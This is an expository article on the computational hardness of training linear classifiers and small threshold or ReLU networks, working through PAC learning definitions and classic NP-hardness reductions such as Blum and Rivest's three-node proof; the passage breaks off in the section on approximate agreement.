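# Computational hardness of training small neural networks and linear classifiers

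## What it means for training to be hard

Training a model is computationally hard when, as far as anyone knows, every method of fitting it to labelled data takes an impractical amount of time. Since 1978, theoretical computer scientists have proved hardness results for very small models, including a single linear classifier and a neural network with three units.

Engineers routinely train networks with billions of parameters by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in whatever direction lowers the error. This is compatible with the hardness results because each theorem covers a particular class of models, kind of data and standard of success, and changing any of these can make an intractable problem easy.

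### Models and the training problem

A halfspace, or linear classifier, labels a point + or − according to which side of a hyperplane the point lies on. For a point x with n coordinates the formula is

h(x) = sign(w·x + b),

where w is a list of n weights, w·x stands for w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, b is a single number called the bias, and sign gives + for zero or more and − for anything less. In the plane the hyperplane is just a line.

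A two-layer threshold network passes its input to several hidden units, each a halfspace that outputs +1 or −1, and applies a final halfspace to those outputs. For example, with two hidden units g₁ and g₂, the final unit can be sign(g₁(x) + g₂(x) − 1). The expression inside the sign is 1 when both hidden units output +1 and at most −1 otherwise, so the network outputs +1 only where the two halfspaces overlap. In the plane, that region can be a wedge or a strip, which a single line cannot separate from the rest. Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), gives the general version, in which subtracting m − 1 from the sum of m hidden units makes the network compute the intersection of m halfspaces.

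Modern networks mostly use a different unit, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which outputs max(0, w·x + b). A two-layer ReLU network with k hidden units computes

f(x) = a₁·max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₖ·max(0, wₖ·x + bₖ),

where each wⱼ is now a whole list of weights. The output is a number, and the usual measure of error is the squared difference between that number and the label.

The training problem is to find the parameters, within a fixed class of models, that give the least error on m labelled points. For halfspaces, this is easy when some halfspace fits every label. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) describes the standard method. Each labelled point gives one linear inequality in the unknown weights (the point (2, −1) with label + requires 2w₁ − w₂ + b ≥ 0), and linear programming quickly finds a solution to these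 inequalities.

If a few of the labels are wrong, the inequalities may contradict one another. The task is then to satisfy as many as possible, and linear programming no longer solves it. In the plane, a program can still use brute force and try a line through every pair of points, since a thousand points give only about 500,000 pairs. In 100 dimensions, a hyperplane is determined by 100 points, and there are about 10¹³⁹ ways to choose 100 points from a thousand. This is why most hardness theorems let the dimension grow.

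### Learning from random examples

Training concerns a fixed list of points, whereas a learning algorithm must take random examples from some distribution and output a predictor with small error on new examples from the same distribution.

Leslie Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) turned this into a mathematical definition. The learner could call one routine for random positive examples of a concept and another that answered whether a chosen input was an example of it. With probability at least 1 − 1/h, it had to output a program with error at most 1/h, in time polynomial in h and the size of the problem. Valiant used h to bound both the error and the probability of failure, and remarked that two separate parameters would be more precise. Later authors separated them and replaced the two routines with random labelled examples, which gave the model called probably approximately correct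 (PAC) learning.

In its present form the definition runs as follows. Fix a class of functions, an unknown target f in that class and an unknown distribution D over inputs. The learner receives pairs (x, f(x)) with x drawn from D, and outputs a predictor h. Write error(h) for the probability that h(x) ≠ f(x) when x is a fresh draw from D. The learner succeeds if, for every f in the class, every D, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1,

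Pr[error(h) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, for instance, at least 99 runs in 100 must produce a predictor that mislabels at most 5% of new inputs. An efficient learner runs in time polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ.

Three choices vary this definition, and most disputes about what a hardness result means come down to them.

A proper learner must output a member of the class, so a proper learner for halfspaces returns a weight vector w and a bias b. An improper learner may output any efficient program, so it could answer a halfspace problem with a polynomial or a large network that predicts just as well. The program must be efficient because otherwise a learner could return one that stores the examples and does the whole search each time it makes a prediction.

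In the realizable setting, some model in the class labels every input correctly, as when an unknown halfspace generated the labels. In the agnostic setting, there may be no such model, as when some of those labels were recorded incorrectly. The learner must then reach error at most OPT + ε, where OPT is the error of the best model in the class on the given distribution. If the best halfspace mislabels 3% of inputs and ε = 0.01, the learner's error must be at most 4%.

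A distribution-free guarantee must hold for every input distribution, including one chosen by an adversary. A distribution-specific guarantee covers only one particular distribution, most often the standard Gaussian, whose coordinates are independent draws from the same bell curve.

Pathak points out in *Computational Complexity of Binary Classification* that agnostic learning is at least as hard as realizable learning, which is a special case of it, and that proper learning is at least as hard as improper learning, since a proper learner also meets the improper requirement. A proof that improper, realizable learning is hard therefore applies to the other combinations too, while a proof for proper, agnostic learning applies only to that combination.

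### Polynomial time, NP-hardness and reductions

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. Theorists call a problem tractable if a polynomial-time algorithm solves it, and intractable otherwise. For n = 100, n² is ten thousand steps, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, which would take a machine doing a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years.

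NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. One example is graph 3-colouring. A graph is a set of vertices with edges joining some pairs of them, and the problem is to decide whether each vertex can be given one of three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Checking a colouring is fast, but finding one seems to require a search. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has proved that NP-hard problems need more than polynomial time. This conjecture, written P ≠ NP, is the most familiar hardness assumption, meaning an unproved statement on which a hardness result rests.

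Reductions connect these ideas to training. A reduction efficiently translates one problem into another, so that solving the second solves the first. To show that training is hard, one translates a problem already known to be hard, such as 3-colouring, into a data set. A translation in the other direction, from training into 3-colouring, would not show that training is hard.

Servedio presents a reduction small enough to check by hand, which goes back to work by Leonard Pitt and Valiant in the 1980s. The models are three-term formulas, each an OR of three terms, where a term is an AND of input bits or their negations. The reduction starts from a graph with n vertices. For each vertex i, it creates the n-bit string with a 0 in position i and 1s elsewhere, labelled +. For each edge between i and j, it creates the string with 0s in positions i and j and 1s elsewhere, labelled −. Some three-term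 formula fits all the labels if and only if the graph has a 3-colouring.

Suppose there are four vertices, with 1, 2 and 3 all joined to each other and 4 joined only to 3. The + points are 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110, and the − points are 0011, 0101, 1001 and 1100. Colour vertices 1 and 4 red, 2 blue and 3 green. For each colour, take the AND of the variables whose vertices do not have that colour:

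- red: x₂ AND x₃
- blue: x₁ AND x₃ AND x₄
- green: x₁ AND x₂ AND x₄

The OR of the three terms accepts every + point. For example, 0111 satisfies the red term. The OR rejects every − point because such a point has 0s at two vertices of different colours, and every term contains the variable for at least one of those vertices.

Conversely, if some three-term formula fits the labels, we can colour each vertex by a term that is true on its + point. If two joined vertices i and j had the same colour, that term would be true on both of their + points, so it could not mention xᵢ or xⱼ, or contain the negation of any other variable. It would then also be true on the − point for the edge between them, where the formula must be false. So joined vertices always get different colours. If we also join vertex 4 to vertices 1 and 2, the four vertices need four colours, so no three-term formula fits the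 data.

Theorists call a small group of points like this a gadget. They place the points so that any model fitting them must correspond to one of a few intended options, here a colour. The reductions for halfspaces and for three-unit networks follow the same plan with different gadgets.

The example also shows how much the difficulty can depend on the permitted output. The halfspace x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ ≥ 2.5 labels every point correctly, and for n vertices the threshold n − 1.5 does the same, whether or not the graph has a 3-colouring. The problem is hard only because the output must be a three-term formula. An improper learner can learn three-term formulas in polynomial time by outputting a larger kind of formula, an AND of many three-part ORs.

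Pathak gives a short argument that if training is hard, so is proper learning. Suppose a proper learner must reach error below 1/m on a distribution that puts equal probability on each of the m constructed points. A single mistake would give an error of 1/m, so a learner that succeeds makes none and has solved the training problem. If it fails, we can quickly detect this by checking its output against the points. This is an example of a hard distribution, a joint distribution of inputs and labels on which a proof shows that learning fails. Because learners use random draws, the argument assumes NP ≠ RP, which is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP and also rules out fast randomized algorithms for NP-hard problems.

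### The worst case and the typical case

NP-hardness concerns the worst instance of each size. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, but one may well solve nearly all the instances that arise in practice. For example, if each pair among 100 vertices is joined with probability 1/2, the graph contains on average about 61,000 groups of four mutually joined vertices, and any one such group rules out a 3-colouring. A program can check all 3.9 million groups of four almost instantly, so typical graphs of this kind are easy, and the hard ones are carefully balanced exceptions.

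Zhao likewise cautions that the best-known theorem in the field, the NP-hardness of fitting a three-node threshold network, should not be read as a claim that small networks are impossible to train in practice. Such proofs construct their data sets by translating colouring problems or logical puzzles, and a collection of photographs or medical records has no obvious reason to resemble those data sets. A worst-case theorem does not establish whether it does.

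### Too little data or too little time

A learner can fail because the examples do not contain enough information, or because extracting the information takes too long. The results in this field are about time. A simple bound makes the difference concrete. For a finite class of H functions, any member that fits

m = (1/ε)(ln H + ln(1/δ))

random examples has error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Consider three-term formulas over 100 variables. In each term a variable appears plain, negated or not at all, so there are 27 possibilities per variable and at most 27¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³, formulas. For 1% error and 99% confidence the bound gives about 33,400 examples, a modest data set. The examples pin down a good formula. Trying the formulas one after another would take 10¹⁴³ attempts, and the reduction above is strong evidence that no clever shortcut finds a fitting formula in every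 case.

Halfspaces form an infinite class, but a similar bound applies, with ln H essentially replaced by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For halfspaces in n dimensions it is n + 1, so the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to n. Pathak notes that the VC dimension governs how much data is needed in all four combinations of proper or improper with realizable or agnostic. Computing time can differ enormously between them. Servedio observes that an algorithm with unlimited time can learn even the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which is far richer than any small network, from polynomially many examples.

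### Four questions to ask of a hardness result

1. What may the learner output? If the proof covers only proper learners, some other kind of predictor may still succeed, as with the three-term formulas.

2. Which inputs and labels does the proof use? Shamir (2016), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, observes that distribution-free results rely on "carefully crafted distributions", and he separates the distribution of the inputs from the function that labels them, since either may be artificial while the other looks natural. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2023) makes the related point that distribution-free hardness does not imply hardness under any specific distribution, such as the Gaussian.

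3. What error does the proof rule out? It may be the exact minimum on a data set, OPT + ε, or anything noticeably better than tossing a coin. Ruling out a weaker goal is a stronger result. Hardness in the realizable setting applies automatically to the agnostic one, as *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (2014) notes.

4. Which assumption carries the proof? Some assumption is unavoidable, because if P = NP then a fast learner exists for every reasonable class. For proper learning, P ≠ NP or NP ≠ RP is usually enough: according to *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (2013), the standard proof shows that it is NP-hard to tell a realizable sample from an unrealizable one. Improper learning has needed stronger assumptions, about problems that stay hard on random instances or about the security of codes. If someone refutes the assumption, the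 reduction remains correct but no longer gives a reason to think the task is hard.

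## The first reductions: one linear classifier and a three-node network, 1978 to 1995

### Data that a halfspace can fit

Call a data set separable if some halfspace labels all of it correctly. To find one, we solve the inequalities that the points impose on the weights. For example, take the four corners of the unit square, label (1, 1) with + and the other three with −. To keep every point clear of the boundary, we can ask for w·x + b to be at least 1 on + points and at most −1 on − points:

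- (0, 0): b ≤ −1
- (1, 0): w₁ + b ≤ −1
- (0, 1): w₂ + b ≤ −1
- (1, 1): w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ 1

One solution is w = (2, 2) and b = −3. Requiring at least 1 instead of "more than zero" doesn't change whether a solution exists, since we can multiply any solution by a large enough number. Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that linear programming solves such systems in polynomial time.

This depends on the weights being free to take any value. *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (Pitt and Valiant, 1988) showed that if the weights must all be 0 or 1, as in the rule "it is an elephant if it has at least 5 of these 12 features", even deciding whether some halfspace fits all the labels is NP-hard.

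Now change the label of (0, 0) to +, so that opposite corners of the square share a label. A halfspace that fits all four points needs

b ≥ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ 0 for the + corners, and
w₁ + b < 0 and w₂ + b < 0 for the − corners.

Adding the first pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0, and adding the second pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, a contradiction. Geometrically, the two diagonals of the square cross at its centre, which would have to lie on both sides of the line. Most of the proofs in this section rely on this square.

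### Allowing mistakes

When no halfspace fits every label, the hard part is choosing which points to misclassify, since 50 points have about 10¹⁵ subsets. Once we have chosen them, linear programming can find a halfspace that fits the rest.

The first hardness proof came in 1978 from a problem about voters. Each voter's preferences on d political issues form a vector, and a candidate wants a position that a majority is likely to support. Johnson and Preparata's *The Densest Hemisphere Problem* states this geometrically as finding the hemisphere that contains the most of n given points on a sphere. A hemisphere is the part of the sphere inside a halfspace with b = 0. Such a halfspace labels a − point x correctly when −x is on its + side. So if we replace every − point x by −x, finding the densest hemisphere is the same as finding the halfspace through the origin that makes the fewest mistakes.

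They proved this NP-complete, meaning both NP-hard and in NP, by reduction from maximum 2-satisfiability. That problem gives a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂" and asks whether some assignment of true and false makes at least N of them true. Deciding whether all the clauses can be true at once is easy, as is deciding whether a halfspace fits all the points, but both problems become hard when the goal is to satisfy as many clauses or fit as many points as possible.

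The translation gives each variable one coordinate of the unknown direction p, and the sign of that coordinate is the truth value. One further coordinate, r, serves as a reference. The clause "x₁ or not x₂" becomes a vector with 4 in position 1, −4 in position 2 and 1 in the reference position. If p₁ and p₂ are each 1 or −1 and r = 1.5, the product of p with this vector is

4p₁ − 4p₂ + 1.5.

This is 9.5 when both halves of the clause are true, 1.5 when one is, and −6.5 when neither is, so the hemisphere around p contains the vector exactly when the assignment satisfies the clause. The construction also includes many extra vectors, and any p with r ≤ 0, or with a variable's coordinate too close to zero, loses more of these than it could gain from all the clauses together. Every coordinate in the construction is −4, −2, −1, 0, 1 or 4, so the hardness does not depend on numbers with many digits.

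The hardness comes from the dimension d, which grows with the number of variables. For fixed d, Johnson and Preparata gave an algorithm that takes about n^(d−1) log n steps, and they recommended it for d up to about 4.

### One halfspace and the smallest vertex cover

*Robust Trainability of Single Neurons* (Höffgen, Simon and Van Horn, 1994) proved the corresponding theorem for halfspaces with a bias and inputs of only 0s and 1s. A reduction adapted from one in that paper shows why the theorem is true and is short enough to prove in full.

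The source problem is vertex cover. A vertex cover of a graph is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge, and it is NP-hard to find the smallest one. Given a graph with n vertices, write eᵢ for the point in n dimensions with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. The data set contains:

- n + 1 copies of the origin, labelled +
- n + 1 copies of eᵢ + eⱼ for each edge between i and j, labelled +
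- one copy of eᵢ for each vertex i, labelled −

The claim is that the fewest mistakes any halfspace can make equals the size of the smallest vertex cover.

First, any vertex cover U gives a halfspace that makes exactly |U| mistakes. Its weights are wᵢ = 1 for the vertices in U and wᵢ = −1 for the others, with b = 1/2. The origin gets the value 1/2, which is correct. Every edge has at least one end in U because U is a cover, so an edge gets either 2.5 or 0.5, and both are correct. A vertex outside U gets −0.5, which is correct, and a vertex in U gets 1.5, which is a mistake.

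Second, the best halfspace gives a cover. The halfspace that labels everything + makes only n mistakes, one per vertex, so the best halfspace makes at most n. It must therefore label the origin and every edge point correctly, as +, because each of those has n + 1 copies. For any edge between i and j, it cannot also label both eᵢ and eⱼ as −, because that would be the impossible square again. So it mislabels at least one end of every edge. The vertices it mislabels form a cover, so it makes at least as many mistakes as the smallest cover has members.

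For a triangle, n = 3, and the data set has 4 copies of the origin, 12 edge points and 3 vertex points, 19 in all. The smallest vertex cover has two vertices, because a single vertex misses the opposite edge. The best halfspace therefore classifies 17 of the 19 points correctly. One such halfspace has w = (1, 1, −1) and b = 1/2.

The data set stays small. A graph with 100 vertices and 300 edges gives 30,501 points, which a modern computer can easily store. A fast method for finding the best halfspace on every such data set would give a fast method for vertex cover, and hence for every problem in NP.

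Höffgen and colleagues used their own version, without the copies, to prove a slightly different theorem. Deciding whether some halfspace makes no mistakes on one class and captures a given fraction of the other, say 60%, is NP-complete for every fixed fraction strictly between 0 and 1. For the problem of making the fewest mistakes, they gave a reduction that never repeats a point and also rules out approximating the minimum within any constant factor.

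The labels in the vertex-cover data follow a very simple rule, though. Points with a single 1 are −, and points with no 1s or two 1s are +. The strip

0.5 ≤ x₁ + … + xₙ ≤ 1.5

contains every − point and no + point, whatever the graph. Two hidden units can cut out a strip, so a three-node threshold network fits the data perfectly, and we can write down its weights without looking at the edges. Höffgen and colleagues drew attention to this in their own construction. They suggested that a learning method should perhaps enlarge its model when the current one is overstretched. They also allowed that worst-case distributions might simply not occur in practice.

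So adding two nodes removes this particular obstacle. It does not make training easy in general.

### Judd's networks and Megiddo's two planes

J. Stephen Judd began the study of networks in 1987 with what he called the loading problem. Given a network with fixed wiring and a list of examples, the problem is to decide whether some setting of the nodes makes the network produce the right output on every example. Judd (1988), in *Neural Network Design and the Complexity of Learning*, proved this NP-complete by reducing 3SAT to it. 3SAT is the problem of satisfying a logical formula whose clauses have three literals each. Honavar (1992), in a *Book Review* of the later book version, notes that the loading problem stays NP-complete if the network has depth at most 2 and each node has at most three inputs, if the network need only get 67% of the examples right, or if there are only three examples.

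Three examples are enough because the network is part of the instance, so the reduction can write the formula into the wiring. This also limits the theorem's relevance to a practitioner, who chooses the network. The wiring in Judd's proof is irregular, the number of hidden nodes grows with the number of inputs, and the theorem does not identify any single network that is hard to train. Judd also looked for wirings that avoid the difficulty. For shallow networks, he defined a graph of how the groups of nodes feeding different outputs overlap. Loading takes polynomial time if this graph is close enough to a tree, but is NP-complete if the graph is a two-dimensional grid.

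Honavar's main objection is that Judd measures difficulty by the size of the network and of the data set, and neither captures regularity in the data, such as similar inputs having similar outputs. Honavar thought that compact, connected visual patterns, unlike random dots, might well be tractable on a suitable architecture, and Judd's theorem does not rule this out.

Nimrod Megiddo proved a hardness result that did not rely on strange networks. *On the Complexity of Polyhedral Separability*, a 1986 research report published in 1988, shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether two hyperplanes can separate a set P from a set Q, so that P lies on the inner side of both planes and every point of Q lies outside at least one. This is the training problem for two hidden units whose outputs feed an AND.

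His gadget works on one axis at a time. The origin is in P, so we can write the inner sides of the planes as u·z < 1 and v·z < 1. For each coordinate j, P also contains the points 1/7 and −1/7 on the j-th axis, and Q contains the points 1/6 and −1/6. The P points force both uⱼ and vⱼ to lie between −7 and 7. The Q point at 1/6 forces uⱼ or vⱼ above 6, and the one at −1/6 forces uⱼ or vⱼ below −6. So one of uⱼ and vⱼ lies between 6 and 7, and the other between −7 and −6. The sign of uⱼ can then represent the truth value of a variable, and vⱼ always has the opposite sign.

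For each clause, P contains one more point that enforces it. For a clause of six variables, "x₁ or x₂ or … or x₆", this is the point with −1/30 in the first six positions, which requires u₁ + … + u₆ > −30. The sum is below −36 if all six variables are false and above 6 − 35 = −29 if at least one is true, so the inequality holds exactly when the clause is true. The plane v must satisfy the same condition with every truth value reversed, so Megiddo started from formulas that are satisfiable exactly when their reversed versions are, and showed that deciding satisfiability is still hard for these formulas.

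Megiddo's proof needs points at two different distances along the same axis, so it fails if every input must be 0 or 1. He also showed that the problem is NP-complete in the plane when the number of lines is not fixed, but solvable in polynomial time when both the dimension and the number of hyperplanes are fixed. Much later, Froese and Hertrich's *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* settled several fixed-dimension questions for threshold and ReLU networks.

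### Blum and Rivest's three-node network

*Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (Blum and Rivest, 1988) studies a single design, a two-layer threshold network with two hidden units that each receive all n binary inputs. Back-propagation had just made multi-layer training popular, and Blum and Rivest wanted to know whether back-propagation was slow because of a flaw in the method or because the task itself is hard. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some choice of weights makes this network fit a given list of examples.

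The source problem is set splitting. Given a set S and a collection of its subsets, we must decide whether S can be divided into two parts, S₁ and S₂, so that no subset in the collection lies wholly inside one part. Equivalently, we must decide whether the elements of S can be coloured with two colours so that no subset in the collection is all one colour. Pitt and Valiant used this colouring form to show that even formulas with two terms are hard to learn properly.

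The translation uses one coordinate for each element of S:

- the origin, labelled +
- eᵢ for each element sᵢ, labelled −
- for each subset, the point with 1s at its members and 0s elsewhere, labelled +

Blum and Rivest's example has S = {s₁, s₂, s₃} and the subsets {s₁, s₂} and {s₂, s₃}. The + points are 000, 110 and 011, and the − points are 100, 010 and 001. Suppose for now that the output unit computes an AND. Then every + point must lie on the positive side of both planes defined by the hidden units, and each − point must lie on the negative side of at least one.

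A splitting gives the planes. Here S₁ = {s₁, s₃} and S₂ = {s₂} splits both subsets. For the first plane, give weight −1 to the members of S₁, weight n = 3 to everything else, and bias 1/2. For the second, do the same with S₂. The two expressions are

first: −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ + 1/2
second: 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ + 1/2

| Point | Label | First | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | + | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 110 | + | 2.5 | 2.5 |
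| 011 | + | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | − | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| 010 | − | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| 001 | − | −0.5 | 3.5 |

Every + point has positive values in both columns, and every − point has a negative value in one. The same construction works for any splitting. A subset that does not lie inside S₁ has at least one member with weight n and at most n − 1 members with weight −1, so the first expression is at least 1.5 at its point.

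Conversely, suppose two such planes exist. Put sᵢ into S₁ if the first plane cuts off eᵢ, and into S₂ otherwise, in which case the second plane must cut it off. If some subset with k members lay wholly inside S₁, then wᵢ + b < 0 for each member, so the sum of those weights plus kb would be negative. Since the origin is +, b is at least 0, so the sum of the weights plus b would also be negative. But that sum is the first plane's value at the subset's point, which must be at least 0. So no subset lies inside S₁, and the same argument applies to S₂.

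Adding the third subset, {s₁, s₃}, adds the + point 101. Every pair of elements must now be split between the two parts, which is impossible with three elements. Likewise, one of the two planes must cut off at least two of the three − points, say 100 and 010, while keeping 000 and 110 on its positive side. These four points are the corners of a square with opposite corners labelled alike, so no plane can separate them.

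### The six extra points

The argument so far assumes that the output unit computes an AND, but other output weights are possible, and some of them break the proof. If the output unit computes an OR, the network can confine all the − points to one region instead of the + points. The strip from the vertex-cover data does this. With the unsplittable collection of three pairs, 0.5 ≤ x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1.5 contains 100, 010 and 001 and none of the four + points. The strip works for every collection whose subsets all have at least two members. Unless the reduction rules this out, the network can fit all of these data sets whether or not the collection can be split, and the reduction fails.

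Blum and Rivest's remedy is a gadget of six points in three new coordinates. All the earlier points have 0 there, and the new points have 0 in the old coordinates. In the new coordinates the points are:

- 101 and 011, labelled +
- 100, 010, 001 and 111, labelled −

The origin, which is already +, belongs to the same small cube. Its three + points are arranged so that each pair of them has the same midpoint as some pair of − points:

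- 000 and 101 have the same midpoint as 100 and 001
- 000 and 011 have the same midpoint as 010 and 001
- 101 and 011 have the same midpoint as 001 and 111

A plane with all four − points on one side can therefore have at most one + point on the other. Two such planes can cut off at most two of the three + points, so they cannot confine the − points to a region with no + points. This rules out the OR, as well as a single plane that separates the + points from the − points.

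The AND remains possible. With u, v and t as the new coordinates, we can add u + v − t to the first plane's expression and subtract it from the second's. At 101 and 011 this quantity is 0, so both expressions stay at 1/2. The first expression falls to −1/2 at 001, and the second falls to −1/2 at 100, 010 and 111. All six points are therefore classified correctly, and the earlier points are unaffected because u, v and t are 0 there.

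The example's data set has 12 points in six dimensions, or 13 with the third subset. A three-node network can fit the 12 points but not the 13. For a set with hundreds of elements and subsets, deciding whether a three-node network can fit the data is as hard as any problem in NP.

Blum and Rivest also proved that training remains NP-complete if the two hidden units must have identical weights and differ only in their thresholds, or if all the weights must be 1 or −1. The same is true for larger networks whose output unit must compute an AND, with any number of hidden units up to a fixed power of n.

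### Adding products of inputs

They also pointed out a way round the difficulty. Consider a network whose output unit computes the exclusive or (XOR) of the two hidden units, meaning that it outputs + when exactly one of them does. Training this network is NP-complete as well, if inputs may take three values. But suppose we give a single halfspace the original n inputs together with all products of pairs. Any data set that the XOR network can fit is then separable, and linear programming fits it. The reason is that whether two hidden units agree depends only on the sign of the product

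(w·x + b)(w′·x + b′),

and if we multiply this out we get a weighted sum of inputs and of products of two inputs. With 100 inputs the halfspace has about 5,000 weights instead of 100, which is easily manageable.

The remedy goes further than the XOR network. The data in the main proof, gadget and all, also become separable once we add products of pairs. For the original coordinates take

3/4 − (x₁ + … + xₙ) + 2 × (the sum of xᵢxⱼ over all pairs),

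which is 3/4 at the origin, −1/4 on a point with a single 1, and at least 3/4 on a point with two or more. For the gadget, add −(u + v + t) + 2ut + 2vt − 2uv. This brings the total to 3/4 on 101 and 011 and to −1/4 on the four − points. The formula is the same whether or not the collection can be split. So the labels are easy to fit and easy to predict, and the hard part is deciding whether a network of the prescribed form can produce them.

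Blum and Rivest pointed out that a training problem hard for one network may be easy with a different network or input encoding.

### From a data set to a distribution

Pitt and Valiant had already carried hardness over from training to proper learning in 1988, by making the constructed points equally likely. They used one uniform distribution for the + points and another for the − points, but a single uniform distribution over all the points works just as well.

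Suppose we had an efficient proper learner for three-node networks that worked for every distribution. A program could use it to solve set splitting. Given an instance, the program builds the m points, draws labeled examples from them uniformly at random, and asks the learner for error below 1/m (1/13, for instance, in the 12-point example). If the set can be split, some three-node network labels every point correctly, so with high probability the learner returns a network with error below 1/m. That network makes no mistakes, because a single mistake would give an error of 1/m, and the program can read the splitting off its two hidden units. If the set cannot be split, no three-node network labels every point correctly, so whatever the learner returns will fail when the program checks it against the list. The program never gives a false yes and rarely gives a false no. Since set splitting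 is NP-complete, such a program would show that NP = RP.

Höffgen and colleagues applied the same step to a single halfspace in the agnostic setting. The program requires the learner's error rate to be within 1/(m + 1) of the best halfspace's, rather than zero. With the 19 points from the triangle, OPT is 2/19, about 0.105. Adding 1/20 gives 0.155, which is less than 3/19, about 0.158. The learner can therefore make two mistakes but not three, so its number of mistakes gives the exact size of the smallest cover.

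Pitt and Valiant cautioned that their proofs "indicate infeasibility for particular distributions only" and that natural families of distributions might still be learnable.

The hard distributions are very odd. With 100 inputs, such a distribution puts all its probability on a few hundred of about 10³⁰ possible points. The data encode only a combinatorial problem. Each coordinate stands for a vertex of a graph or an element of a set, and each point represents a vertex, edge, element or subset, except for the origin and the gadget points, which are the same in every instance.

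Proofs of this type, with only polynomially many points, also cannot show that improper learning, where the learner may output any program, is hard. If a distribution puts equal probability on 500 points, about 5,400 random draws will include every one of them with 99% probability, and the learner can then return a lookup table that makes no mistakes. Servedio calls such results representation-dependent because they concern the form of the output, not whether the labels are predictable.

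### Hidden units with continuous output

Blum and Rivest proved their theorem for units whose output jumps from −1 to +1, but back-propagation needs units whose output changes smoothly, usually a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve such as 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)). They expected the theorem to hold for such units too, but left the question open.

DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag (1995) proved in *On the Complexity of Training Neural Networks with Continuous Activation Functions* that fitting the three-node network to 0/1 inputs is still NP-complete when its two hidden units are saturated linear units and its output is a threshold unit. A saturated linear unit is continuous. It outputs 0 for negative inputs, the input itself between 0 and 1, and 1 above that.

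The proof follows Blum and Rivest's, with all subsets of size three, but there is a new difficulty because hidden units can now output intermediate values, which the output unit can trade off against each other. As a result, three halfspaces may bound the + region instead of two. The third is not independent, since its weights are the sums of the weights of the first two. Still, it could cut off elements that neither of the others does, and the planes would then divide S into three parts, which is easier than dividing it into two.

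DasGupta and colleagues showed that one can always empty the third part. Each element in it has two weights with a negative sum, so at least one of them is negative. The + labels on the subsets force certain other weights to be positive. These sign conditions guarantee that one can move every element of the third part into one of the other two so that no subset lies entirely in one part, and a 2-SAT algorithm finds such a reassignment in polynomial time. Nine extra points, six of them Blum and Rivest's, use five new coordinates to exclude the remaining ways of using the output unit. With the same uniform distributions as before, one can then show that proper learning is also hard unless NP = RP. As with threshold units, the problem becomes tractable if the number of inputs is fixed.

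The theorem cannot extend to every smooth S-shaped unit. DasGupta and colleagues cite earlier work that constructed bounded, infinitely differentiable sigmoids for which a small network can fit any data set, so deciding whether a fit exists is trivial. These functions are too artificial to use in practice, but they show that a hardness proof has to use some property of the particular unit. For the standard sigmoid, DasGupta and colleagues conjectured but did not prove that fitting the three-node network is NP-complete.

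Even without hidden units, a network with the standard sigmoid is hard to train if the aim is the least squared error rather than an exact fit. *Training a Single Sigmoidal Neuron Is Hard* (2002) shows that it is NP-hard to find weights that bring a single sigmoid unit's total squared error within (β − α)² of the lowest possible, where α and β are the ends of the unit's output range. The standard sigmoid runs from 0 to 1, so this margin is 1, which is about the squared error from getting one example completely wrong.

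## Approximate fitting of linear classifiers is hard too, 1995 to 2012

The hardness proofs for a single halfspace concerned the exact minimum number of mistakes, so they left open how hard it is to find a halfspace that makes few mistakes, though not the fewest. In the vertex-cover example with 30,501 points, the halfspace that labels everything + makes only 100 mistakes. It can be written down without any computation, and it is right on 99.67% of the points.

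Höffgen and colleagues had also shown that it is hard to come within any constant factor of the fewest mistakes. That is still a strict standard when the best halfspace makes very few mistakes. If the best halfspace makes 5 mistakes on 30,000 points, one that makes 100 times as many still classifies more than 98% of the points correctly.

Ben-David, Eiron and Long, in *On the Difficulty of Approximately Maximizing Agreements*, looked instead at the number of correct labels. If the best halfspace is right on 99% of the points, one that is right on 90% is within a factor of 1.1 of it. A program can always get at least 50%, since labeling every point + or labeling every point − is right on at least half of them. So the open question was how far above 50% a fast method could guarantee.

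### Small gaps

Edoardo Amaldi and Viggo Kann gave the first answer in 1995, proving that it is NP-hard to guarantee a fraction very close to 1 of the best possible number of correct labels. Later papers give this fraction as 261/262, except for Ben-David and colleagues, who give it as 461/462. They then lowered it to 415/418 with a simpler proof.

They started from maximum 2-satisfiability, the problem that Johnson and Preparata had used in 1978. Each clause becomes seven points. For the clause "x₁ or x₂", the points have 0 in every coordinate except the first two, which are:

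- (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), labelled +
- (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), labelled −

The + points are three corners of a square. The missing corner, (−1, −1), represents the one assignment that makes the clause false. The halfspace x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2 contains only (1, 1), so it classifies five of the seven points correctly, the most any halfspace can. A halfspace with two negative weights, which represents setting both variables to false, classifies at most four correctly. For m clauses, the best halfspace therefore classifies 4m points correctly, plus one for each clause that the best assignment satisfies.

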